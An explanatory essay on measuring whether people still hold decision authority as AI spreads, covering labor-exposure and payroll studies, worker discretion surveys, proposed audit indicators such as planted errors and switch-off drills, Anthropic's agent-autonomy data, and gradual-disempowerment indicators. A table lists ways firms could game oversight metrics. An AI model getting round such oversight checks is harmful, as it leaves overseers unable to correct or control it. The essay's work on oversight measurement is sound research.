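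Some of the most detailed evidence on employment comes from the August update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses US payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by β exposure and found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

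Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed group is therefore 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace, with 89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, not dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly for automation, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

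Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Some of the difference in trends predates generative AI, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Still, it has kept widening since August 2025, long after interest rates peaked, so higher rates are a less likely explanation.

Figures on firms measure AI use, not transfers of authority. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about use in producing goods or services, and then it changed the wording to include any business function. The measured rate jumped from about 10 to 17 percent, according to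 the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, although actual use had not surged.

The paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a more detailed supplement to the survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year. Those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment, and 57 percent of them used AI in three or fewer business functions. Even this detail would not distinguish a firm that uses AI to check its underwriters' arithmetic from one that uses it to replace their judgment.

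| Measure | Question it answers | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure index | How much of an underwriter's work could AI speed up? | Same score as B | Same score as A |
| Delegation index | How much of it could an AI agent do? | Same score as B | Same score as A |
| Usage data | How do people use a particular AI model? | Mostly automation, if the model were Claude | Mostly automation, if the model were Claude |
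| Payroll records | How many people work there? | No change | 60 percent fewer |
| Census question | Has the firm used AI in the past two weeks? | Yes | Yes |

The underwriters at Office A would say their office had a problem too if they valued using their own judgment as well as their pay, but a reader of the table would conclude that only Office B had one.

### Four blind spots

The indices score tasks, which may or may not include the decision that matters. A model could halve the time needed to evaluate an application by summarizing the applicant's papers, or by deciding the application and leaving the underwriter to confirm it with a click. Eloundou and colleagues' rule gives both cases the same label because they chose not to separate help from replacement. They also noticed that human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble with tasks where a rule or custom calls for human oversight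 or judgment, such as making decisions.

The scores also don't reflect how much depends on a task. Eloundou and colleagues usually give tasks classed as core to an occupation in O*NET twice the weight of supplemental ones. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño weight tasks by how important they are to the job and how often workers do them, on a scale from yearly or less to hourly or more. At Office B, revising the cut-off every quarter would be near the bottom of that frequency scale. But if 4 percent of applicants score between the old cut-off and the new one, a single revision changes the answer for 2,000 people a year.

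The data may not record who sets the cut-off. A task list describes what people in an occupation usually do. It may list planning as a task for managers, but it does not show who chose the software's goal in a particular office. The list for underwriters would be identical at Office A and Office B, although only Office B's underwriters set the cut-off. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that dividing jobs into tasks might systematically omit some of what competent work requires. The delegation index has a related gap. Even at its highest level, somebody gives the agent a goal, but the index does not distinguish an underwriter who chose that goal from one who received it from headquarters or a supplier.

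Payroll records count an hour of clicking "approve" the same as an hour spent on a difficult case. The delegation index can have a similar flaw, because it counts a legal duty to sign as a barrier to full delegation. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño tell their raters to ignore what the law allows, yet in their own example, a radiology report falls short of full delegation because a licensed radiologist must read the images and sign. Their figure of 2.5 percent therefore does not mean that people decide the other 97.5 percent. Cigna's doctors also had to sign refusals, but they spent 1.2 seconds on each.

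Working hours reveal little about oversight, as Anthropic's employees illustrate. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead build tools to monitor the agents, and the share of interactive AI sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* A count of supervision hours would miss differences in control. An employee with a good monitoring tool may control more than one who tries to read every page, while an employee who only glances at a dashboard may control very little.

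### Surveys that ask workers how free they are

Some official surveys come closer to measuring authority because they ask about it directly. O*NET's *Work Context* questionnaire asks workers how much freedom they have to make decisions without supervision and to determine the "tasks, priorities, or goals" of their job. It also asks how their decisions affect other people and how automated the job is.

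O*NET publishes the answers to these questions as ratings for an entire occupation. If half of all underwriters worked in places like Office A and half in places like Office B, the published rating would combine the two groups. An economist could see that underwriters on average had less freedom than before, but could not tell which offices had taken it away or who had gained it.

Britain has a longer record of how workers' freedom has changed. The Skills and Employment Survey asks people how much influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and to what quality standard. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues report in *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* that the share of employees with high discretion over their tasks fell from 44 percent in 2012 to 34 percent in 2024. IPA, a British organization that promotes employee involvement, puts the 1992 share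 at 62 percent.

Generative AI cannot explain most of this decline. Much of it happened between 1992 and 2001, and the fall from 2017 to 2024 continued the trend since 2012 at almost the same rate. Older software may have contributed, but so may targets, stricter procedures or managers who preferred to make more decisions themselves. The survey also found that formal consultation had become more common while employees' influence declined. In 2024, 74 percent of employees said their employer held meetings where they could express their views, but only 28 percent thought they had significant influence over decisions that affected their work.

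Eurofound's *Trends in job quality*, which presents the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, shows declines in workers' ability to influence how work is organized, apply their own ideas and take part in improving work processes. These declines are consistent with the British results. Yet the combined index of skills and discretion has improved since 2010, because workers have better training and more chances to use and develop their skills. Someone who read only that index would conclude that workers had gained authority.

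The British and European surveys measure how workers experience their jobs. That matters for wellbeing, and Gallie and colleagues found that employees with high task discretion were considerably more satisfied. But an underwriter at Office A might truthfully report a lot of freedom because no manager watches her and she chooses which file to open first. She may not know who set the cut-off. People can also hand over more decisions and expect more freedom as a result. Among about 9,700 Claude users in a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026, those who automated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their autonomy at work. The sample was not representative, and the respondents may have been enthusiasts from the start.

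Layoffs can also raise the averages. If 30 of an office's 100 employees report high discretion and the firm dismisses 60 of the other 70, the share with high discretion rises from 30 to 75 percent, although nobody has gained discretion. Worker surveys also leave out people who lose authority over a system but do not work for the company that runs it, such as a user who cannot get a post restored or an advertiser who can no longer see where an ad appears.

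### What the labor measures are good for

It would be unfair to fault these measures for missing transfers of authority, because their designers did not set out to track them. Eloundou and colleagues describe exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact and make no prediction about how fast firms will adopt AI. A government deciding where to offer retraining needs to know which tasks AI could speed up, and it hardly matters who sets a cut-off.

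The scores also track real behavior reasonably well. Across 101 countries, the share of work that people could delegate to agents has a 0.86 correlation with actual use of Claude. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how several research teams have combined exposure or usage scores with employment data to study how jobs are changing. Without such scores, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could have seen that young workers were doing worse than older ones, but not that the decline was concentrated in exposed occupations.

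Job losses can also be an early sign of lost influence. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions respond to people partly because they need their labor, falling demand for that labor puts people's authority at risk, even while the remaining staff still make every decision. The gap among young workers could also weaken human control more directly. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions make up a smaller share of technical hiring at Anthropic than before, and that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment. In the short term, that may leave more authority with experienced employees, as at Office B. However, people usually learn to judge difficult cases by working on easier ones first. If firms hire few beginners for ten years, they may have trouble finding anyone who can tell when the model is wrong. Bainbridge warned of a similar problem with plant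 operators in 1983.

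## Which measurements would show whether people still decide?

A lender's software could show whether an underwriter still decides anything, which payroll records cannot. It probably logs who changed the approval cut-off, which applications somebody opened, how long each file stayed on the screen and which results a person reversed. An auditor could use these logs to measure how much people still set goals, decide individual applications and override the software. Averaging the three measures into one score would be a mistake, because many quick reviews could then hide the fact that nobody at the lender can change the goal.

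### Who can change the goal, and how fast?

An auditor can count the people who can change a system's objective, weights or thresholds, and time how long a change takes to affect decisions. Suppose the head of credit risk wants to raise the cut-off from 6 to 7.8 percent. If she can enter the new figure herself, it applies the next morning, but if a supplier has to do it, the change might take three months. If the lender decides 50,000 applications a year and 4 percent fall between the old and new cut-offs, it would refuse about 500 people during those three months under a rule it no longer wants.

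The number of changes per year means less, because twenty changes could all be trivial. To correct for this, the auditor can rerun last year's applications with each new setting:

reach of a change = applications with a different result ÷ all applications rerun

A change's reach is the share of results it alters. If a lender raises its cut-off for approving loans and this alters 4 percent of results over a year, while its supplier's updates alter a different 12 percent, the supplier caused three-quarters of the changes in who gets a loan.

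The log should also include reviews that ended without a change. Otherwise, a cut-off that the directors check every quarter and still agree with would look the same in the log as Citigroup's loosened threshold for suspending orders, which stayed the same for two years because nobody reviewed it.

The nearest existing figures cover only who supplies the systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey on the subject with the FCA, drew responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the AI systems firms reported and 53 percent of those they considered highly material, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that 77 percent of firms relied on deep technical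 understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 percent for systems from suppliers.

Suppliers seem to be doing more important work than they were at the time of the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In that survey of 118 firms, suppliers provided a third of all AI uses. Firms rated 16 percent of these as highly material, the same share as for AI uses overall. But the two surveys covered different groups of firms, and the scope of the questions changed. Ten respondents accounted for 62 percent of the highly material systems in 2026, so a few large firms could have produced much of the difference.

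These percentages show only where authority over goals could have moved, because a firm that buys a model can still choose its own cut-off. The Bank could find out whether it moved by asking each firm how long it would take to change the objective of its most important system and whose agreement it would need.

### Which decisions does a person review?

For single decisions, the obvious indicator is the share that software settles alone. It should take account of how much depends on each decision:

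unreviewed share = stakes of decisions that nobody reviewed ÷ stakes of all decisions

Suppose a bank's software decides 9,500 overdraft requests of $200 each on its own, while staff decide 500 mortgage applications of $300,000 each. The software makes 95 percent of the decisions, but those decisions cover only about 1 percent of the money. If the bank then lets the software decide 50 of the mortgages, its share of decisions rises only to 95.5 percent, while its share weighted by dollar value rises to 11 percent.

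The weights depend on whose stakes they measure. In 2024 the Bank of England asked firms to rate their AI uses by factors such as the amount of money or number of customers involved and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. A refused overdraft of $200 barely affects a bank, but it might leave a customer unable to buy food that week. A regulator could publish the share twice, weighted first by the firm's potential loss and then by the customer's.

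Such figures count a click as a review, so they need a measure of review time beside them. The average time can mislead. If a doctor refuses 95 claims in one second each and studies five others for ten minutes each, the average is 31 seconds, which sounds hurried but possible, while the median is one second. An auditor could also time how long a careful colleague needs to read a typical file and report the share of reviews that were shorter.

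Existing surveys don't cover stakes or time in this way, but they do record what firms let AI agents do. Legal 500 reports that 80 percent of the firms that completed the Bank's full questionnaire in 2026 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10 percent expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned uses.

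The 2024 survey also reported a figure of 2 percent for full autonomy, but comparing the two figures can't show whether anything has changed, because the earlier one is a share of AI uses and the new one is a share of firms. If ten firms each had 50 AI systems and one of the 50 acted alone, 2 percent of the systems would be autonomous, but every firm would have one. The 2024 survey also found some degree of automated decision-making in 55 percent of uses, so software also influenced decisions without being fully autonomous.

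By contrast, the consulting firm EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 41 percent of organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21 percent let them initiate financial transactions. The difference may partly reflect the sample, since EY surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, not only British financial firms, but the wording may matter even more. An agent that approves refunds of up to $5,000 under fixed rules could count toward EY's 41 percent but not toward the Bank's 2 percent, because it has authority over something material but little autonomy.

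Both surveys could also miss firms that are reluctant to respond. The Bank's survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) points out, and a firm may not want to tell its regulator that software acts alone. EY sells advice on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that many organizations need such advice.

A survey of decision authority that asks only about AI agents would miss older software with just as much authority, such as conventional trading programs or Robodebt. The survey should instead ask what settles each decision, whatever the technology.

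### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose a lender has a northern and a southern office, and each handles 1,000 automated decisions, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers in each office change 40 decisions, an override rate of 4 percent. In the northern office, only 10 of the 40 changed decisions had been wrong, compared with 36 in the southern office.

| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
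| Decisions changed | 40 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 10 of 50 (20%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 30 of 950 (3.2%) | 4 of 950 (0.4%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 70 | 18 |

The software alone makes 50 mistakes in the northern office, and the reviewers raise the total to 70, so the office would do better without them. The southern office's reviewers remove almost two-thirds of the mistakes. A regulator who knew only the override rate would treat the offices as equal, and demanding a higher rate might lead reviewers to overturn more correct decisions.

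The useful figures are therefore:

errors caught = wrong decisions corrected ÷ all wrong decisions

correct decisions spoiled = right decisions changed ÷ all right decisions

A real office doesn't know how many of its decisions are wrong. It could recheck a random sample, but if 5 percent are wrong, a sample of 100 would contain only about five errors, too few to distinguish a good office from a bad one.

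An auditor can plant errors to estimate what share of the software's mistakes reviewers catch. The auditor invents 100 applicants, has the software give each a result known to be wrong, and mixes these files into the reviewers' queue. If the southern office corrects 72 of them, it catches about 72 percent of errors. The auditor then needs to recheck only the 40 real decisions that reviewers changed. If 36 of those had been wrong, the office probably had about 36 ÷ 0.72 = 50 real errors and missed 14. Because the estimate rests on only 100 planted files, the true catch rate could be anywhere between about 63 and 80 percent.

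This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. If they are so obvious that reviewers catch 90 of the 100, the auditor will infer 40 real errors instead of 50 and overrate the reviewers. Adding all 100 files to a queue of 1,000 would also make errors almost three times as common as usual, which could make reviewers more alert, so the auditor should spread them over many months. Airports use a similar method when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, and so did an experiment that altered GPT-4o's advice to doctors.

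Planted errors work best where people agree on the right answer, such as when the software has misread an applicant's income. They would have helped little with the Virginia judges who showed mercy to young defendants, because no test file can settle a disagreement about a tool's goal. An auditor could list such overrides separately, with each judge's stated reason, and send them to the people who set the goal.

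EY's survey lacks the same figure. It found that 6 percent of organizations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Among organizations that reported incorrect actions by agents, 77 percent of those with these abilities stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62 percent of the others. But an organization can report only the errors it noticed, so poor monitoring could even improve its result by hiding the actions it failed to stop.

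### Appeals and switch-off drills

Appeals provide some evidence of errors that reviewers missed, because the people who file them have a strong reason to look for mistakes. The usual measure is the share of appeals that succeed, but this share can rise when the process gets worse. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 users appeal and 100 get their posts back, a success rate of 20 percent. The platform then hides the appeal button. Only 50 users find it, mostly those with the strongest cases, and 25 succeed. The success rate rises to 50 percent, but 75 fewer people get their posts back. The platform would reveal this if it published the numbers of removals, appeals and reversals together, especially if it also reported how many appeals a person had read.

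None of these figures shows whether people could manage without the system. The firm has to switch it off to find out. If the lender stopped its model for a day, it could time how long automatic refusals took to stop and count how many applications its underwriters decided by themselves. At 50,000 applications a year, about 200 arrive each working day. If the underwriters can decide only 60, the backlog grows by 140 a day and reaches 700 within a working week. The directors would still have the formal authority to turn the model off, but the backlog would make it hard to keep it off for long.

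A drill should also test how good the unaided decisions are. The colonoscopy study in Poland did something similar when it compared doctors' unaided examinations from before and after they had become used to the software. A lender could have an experienced panel recheck a sample of the day's decisions, and repeat the drill every year to see whether its underwriters were losing skill.

Firms seem to know more about their power to stop a system than about what would happen after they stopped it. In EY's survey, 65 percent said they could immediately halt an agent or withdraw its access. That figure is self-reported, and being able to stop a system doesn't ensure that a firm will do so in time, since Knight Capital could also have disconnected its router. Lewis Silkin reports that firms in the Bank's survey rated many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and difficult to replace,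 but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. More generally, controls were stronger before a system went into use than afterwards.

Some financial firms want supervision to rely less on human review. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants said AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and that several proposed more testing and monitoring of a system's outcomes instead. Such checks can work well for finding errors, but good outcomes do not prove that anyone could change the system if outcomes worsened. A firm that drops human review therefore has more reason to test this with drills.

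### Who holds the data, and how can it mislead?

Firms could improve most of these indicators on paper without giving people any more authority. Each can also look bad for a harmless reason.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | How to game it | Innocent explanation for a bad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to change the goal | The firm, in its list of access rights; the supplier, for its own model | Give managers a permission they never use | A short list prevents unauthorized changes |
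| Reach of changes | The firm, if it keeps old cases and settings | Make many small changes that cancel out | The old goal still suits everyone |
| Time to change the goal | The firm and its supplier | Start the clock only after approval | Careful testing takes time |
| Unreviewed share | The firm, in its decision logs | Count every click as a review | Mistakes are cheap and easy to undo |
| Time per review | The firm, in its screen logs | Leave files open during lunch | The cases are simple, or a colleague has prepared them |
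| Errors caught and correct decisions spoiled | Whoever plants the errors and rechecks the changes | Plant obvious errors or warn the reviewers | The planted errors don't resemble real ones |
| Reversals on appeal | The firm, outside appeal bodies and courts | Discourage appeals | People who appeal bring new evidence |
| Switch-off drill | The firm, and a regulator if it attends | Choose a quiet day and call in extra staff | The firm has a tested backup system |

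Indicators are harder to game when they are paired. Reviewers who click through files without reading them lower the share of files left unreviewed, but they also lower the time per review. Leaving files open during lunch raises the recorded time but not the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

Firms hold nearly all the data, so outsiders mostly depend on what firms choose to publish or what a regulator demands. The FCA has moved toward asking for more. It expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. It also expects them to be able to explain who handles day-to-day oversight of AI models, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). A firm could satisfy both expectations with a well-written document, but the results of a drill would be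 harder to tailor to the regulator's expectations.

According to Legal 500, the FCA also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. These reports could give the regulator examples of overrides that worked and overrides that came too late. The number of reports could be misleading, though, because the firms that look hardest for problems will report the most. In EY's survey, 99 percent of organizations had experienced at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year, so a firm that reports none is probably not looking for them.

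### What Anthropic measures about its own agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, to study how people supervise agents. Among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The rise was smooth across new model releases, so better models probably do not explain all of it.

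Users also checked fewer individual actions as they gained experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code carry out every action without approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. They may still have been reviewing its work, but by watching for moments when they needed to step in instead of approving each step.

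Anthropic offers another innocent explanation. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless users change the settings, so some users may have wanted more automation from the start and only later learned how to turn it on. People who disliked working with the agent may also have quit before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

The interruptions are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many were needed. More of them could mean closer attention, harder tasks or an agent that makes more mistakes. Resilient Cyber also reports that users approved 93 percent of the agent's requests. That rate would reflect perfect supervision if the 7 percent they refused were exactly the bad requests, but refusing 7 percent at random would produce the same rate. Researchers could tell these cases apart by planting errors. For example, some volunteers could agree to let their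 agent occasionally propose a harmful command that it could not carry out.

Anthropic uses the study to argue against requiring people to approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit if there were no such requirement, but Cigna's 1.2-second reviews support its point. A rule requiring firms to report how many planted errors their reviewers catch would avoid this objection because it would not dictate when people must approve an action.

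In September 2026, Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude leads this work under human supervision, so a person may still choose or cancel the project, or reject the result. The index therefore measures who directs each step of the work. It could reach 100 percent while people still set every research goal, or stay low while researchers took most of their ideas from conversations with Claude.

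Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model might overrate a model's role, but a constant bias cannot explain the increase. If the same rater with the same instructions had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the projects, the February figure would have been at least 10 percent. A change in the rater, the instructions or the kind of project could explain part of the increase. Independent people could check this by rating a sample of projects from both months without knowing the model's answers or the dates.

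METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which drew on an internal survey of how staff used the company's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's own research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. The September index used a different method, so this criticism does not apply to it directly, but the review still shows why a company's ratings of its own work need an outside check.

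That check requires access to company data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Time per review would be especially informative, because The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code. A queue for review is reassuring because code still waits for a person, but it also gives managers a reason to shorten the reviews. Only figures on errors caught would show what the company lost by doing so.

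### Can a whole society measure its influence?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They admit that measurement is hard, partly because there is no outside reference point for how well an economy or a state serves people. They have not collected the data, so their proposals are best judged by whether anyone could collect it and whether it would show who decides.

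One proposal is to measure AI's share of a country's economic output separately from the shares of labor and capital. National statistics offices and companies hold the necessary accounts, but splitting the income would be difficult. If a lender earns $10 million from loans that its model approved, some of that comes from the model and some from the underwriters, the computers and the money it lent. Companies could change the measured share by paying their own subsidiaries more or less for software. A high share might be harmless if people own the systems, set their goals and receive the income. The figure would help test whether institutions need people's work less than before, but it would not show who makes the decisions.

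Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems primarily make. This comes much closer to measuring decision authority, but only boards and senior managers have the evidence, and "primarily" is hard to define. Suppose a board accepts an AI system's advice on 19 of 20 acquisitions. The directors may have handed over the decision, or the advice may have been good and matched what they already thought. A company could find out more by having directors write down their own choice before they see the advice. If they then change their minds in 12 of the 20 cases, the AI has considerable influence, although it may have persuaded them with good reasons. Directors who wanted to hide their reliance on AI could defeat this test by asking it for advice privately before the meeting.

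Their cultural indicators include the proportion of widely viewed content that people mainly created themselves. Platforms hold the viewing figures but may not know how a video was made, and creators could conceal their use of AI. A low proportion could also have an innocent explanation, such as people using AI to produce stories they had planned in detail. The proportion also doesn't measure who chooses what millions of people see, since a single ranking model could select everything in a feed of human-made work.

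The complexity of legislation is the easiest political indicator to obtain because parliaments publish their laws. Kulveit and colleagues intend it as a rough measure of whether people can still understand the rules. But tax law was hard to read long before AI, and a complicated law may protect people in unusual circumstances. A government could also keep its laws short by leaving the details to software. Counting the words in the Dutch law on student grants would not have revealed that the designers had misinterpreted it.

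The most practical proposal is to measure unsupervised spending by AI. Banks and payment companies already record who or what initiated a payment, or could start to, and the amount spent is a natural measure of the stakes. If "unsupervised" means that nobody approved the individual purchase, the figure includes most of the advertising money that autobidding spends, even though each advertiser set the budget. If setting a budget counts as supervision, a company could give its agent an annual budget of $1 billion and report no unsupervised spending. It would be better to measure how much a system can commit before a person has to agree again, and how often people have refused.
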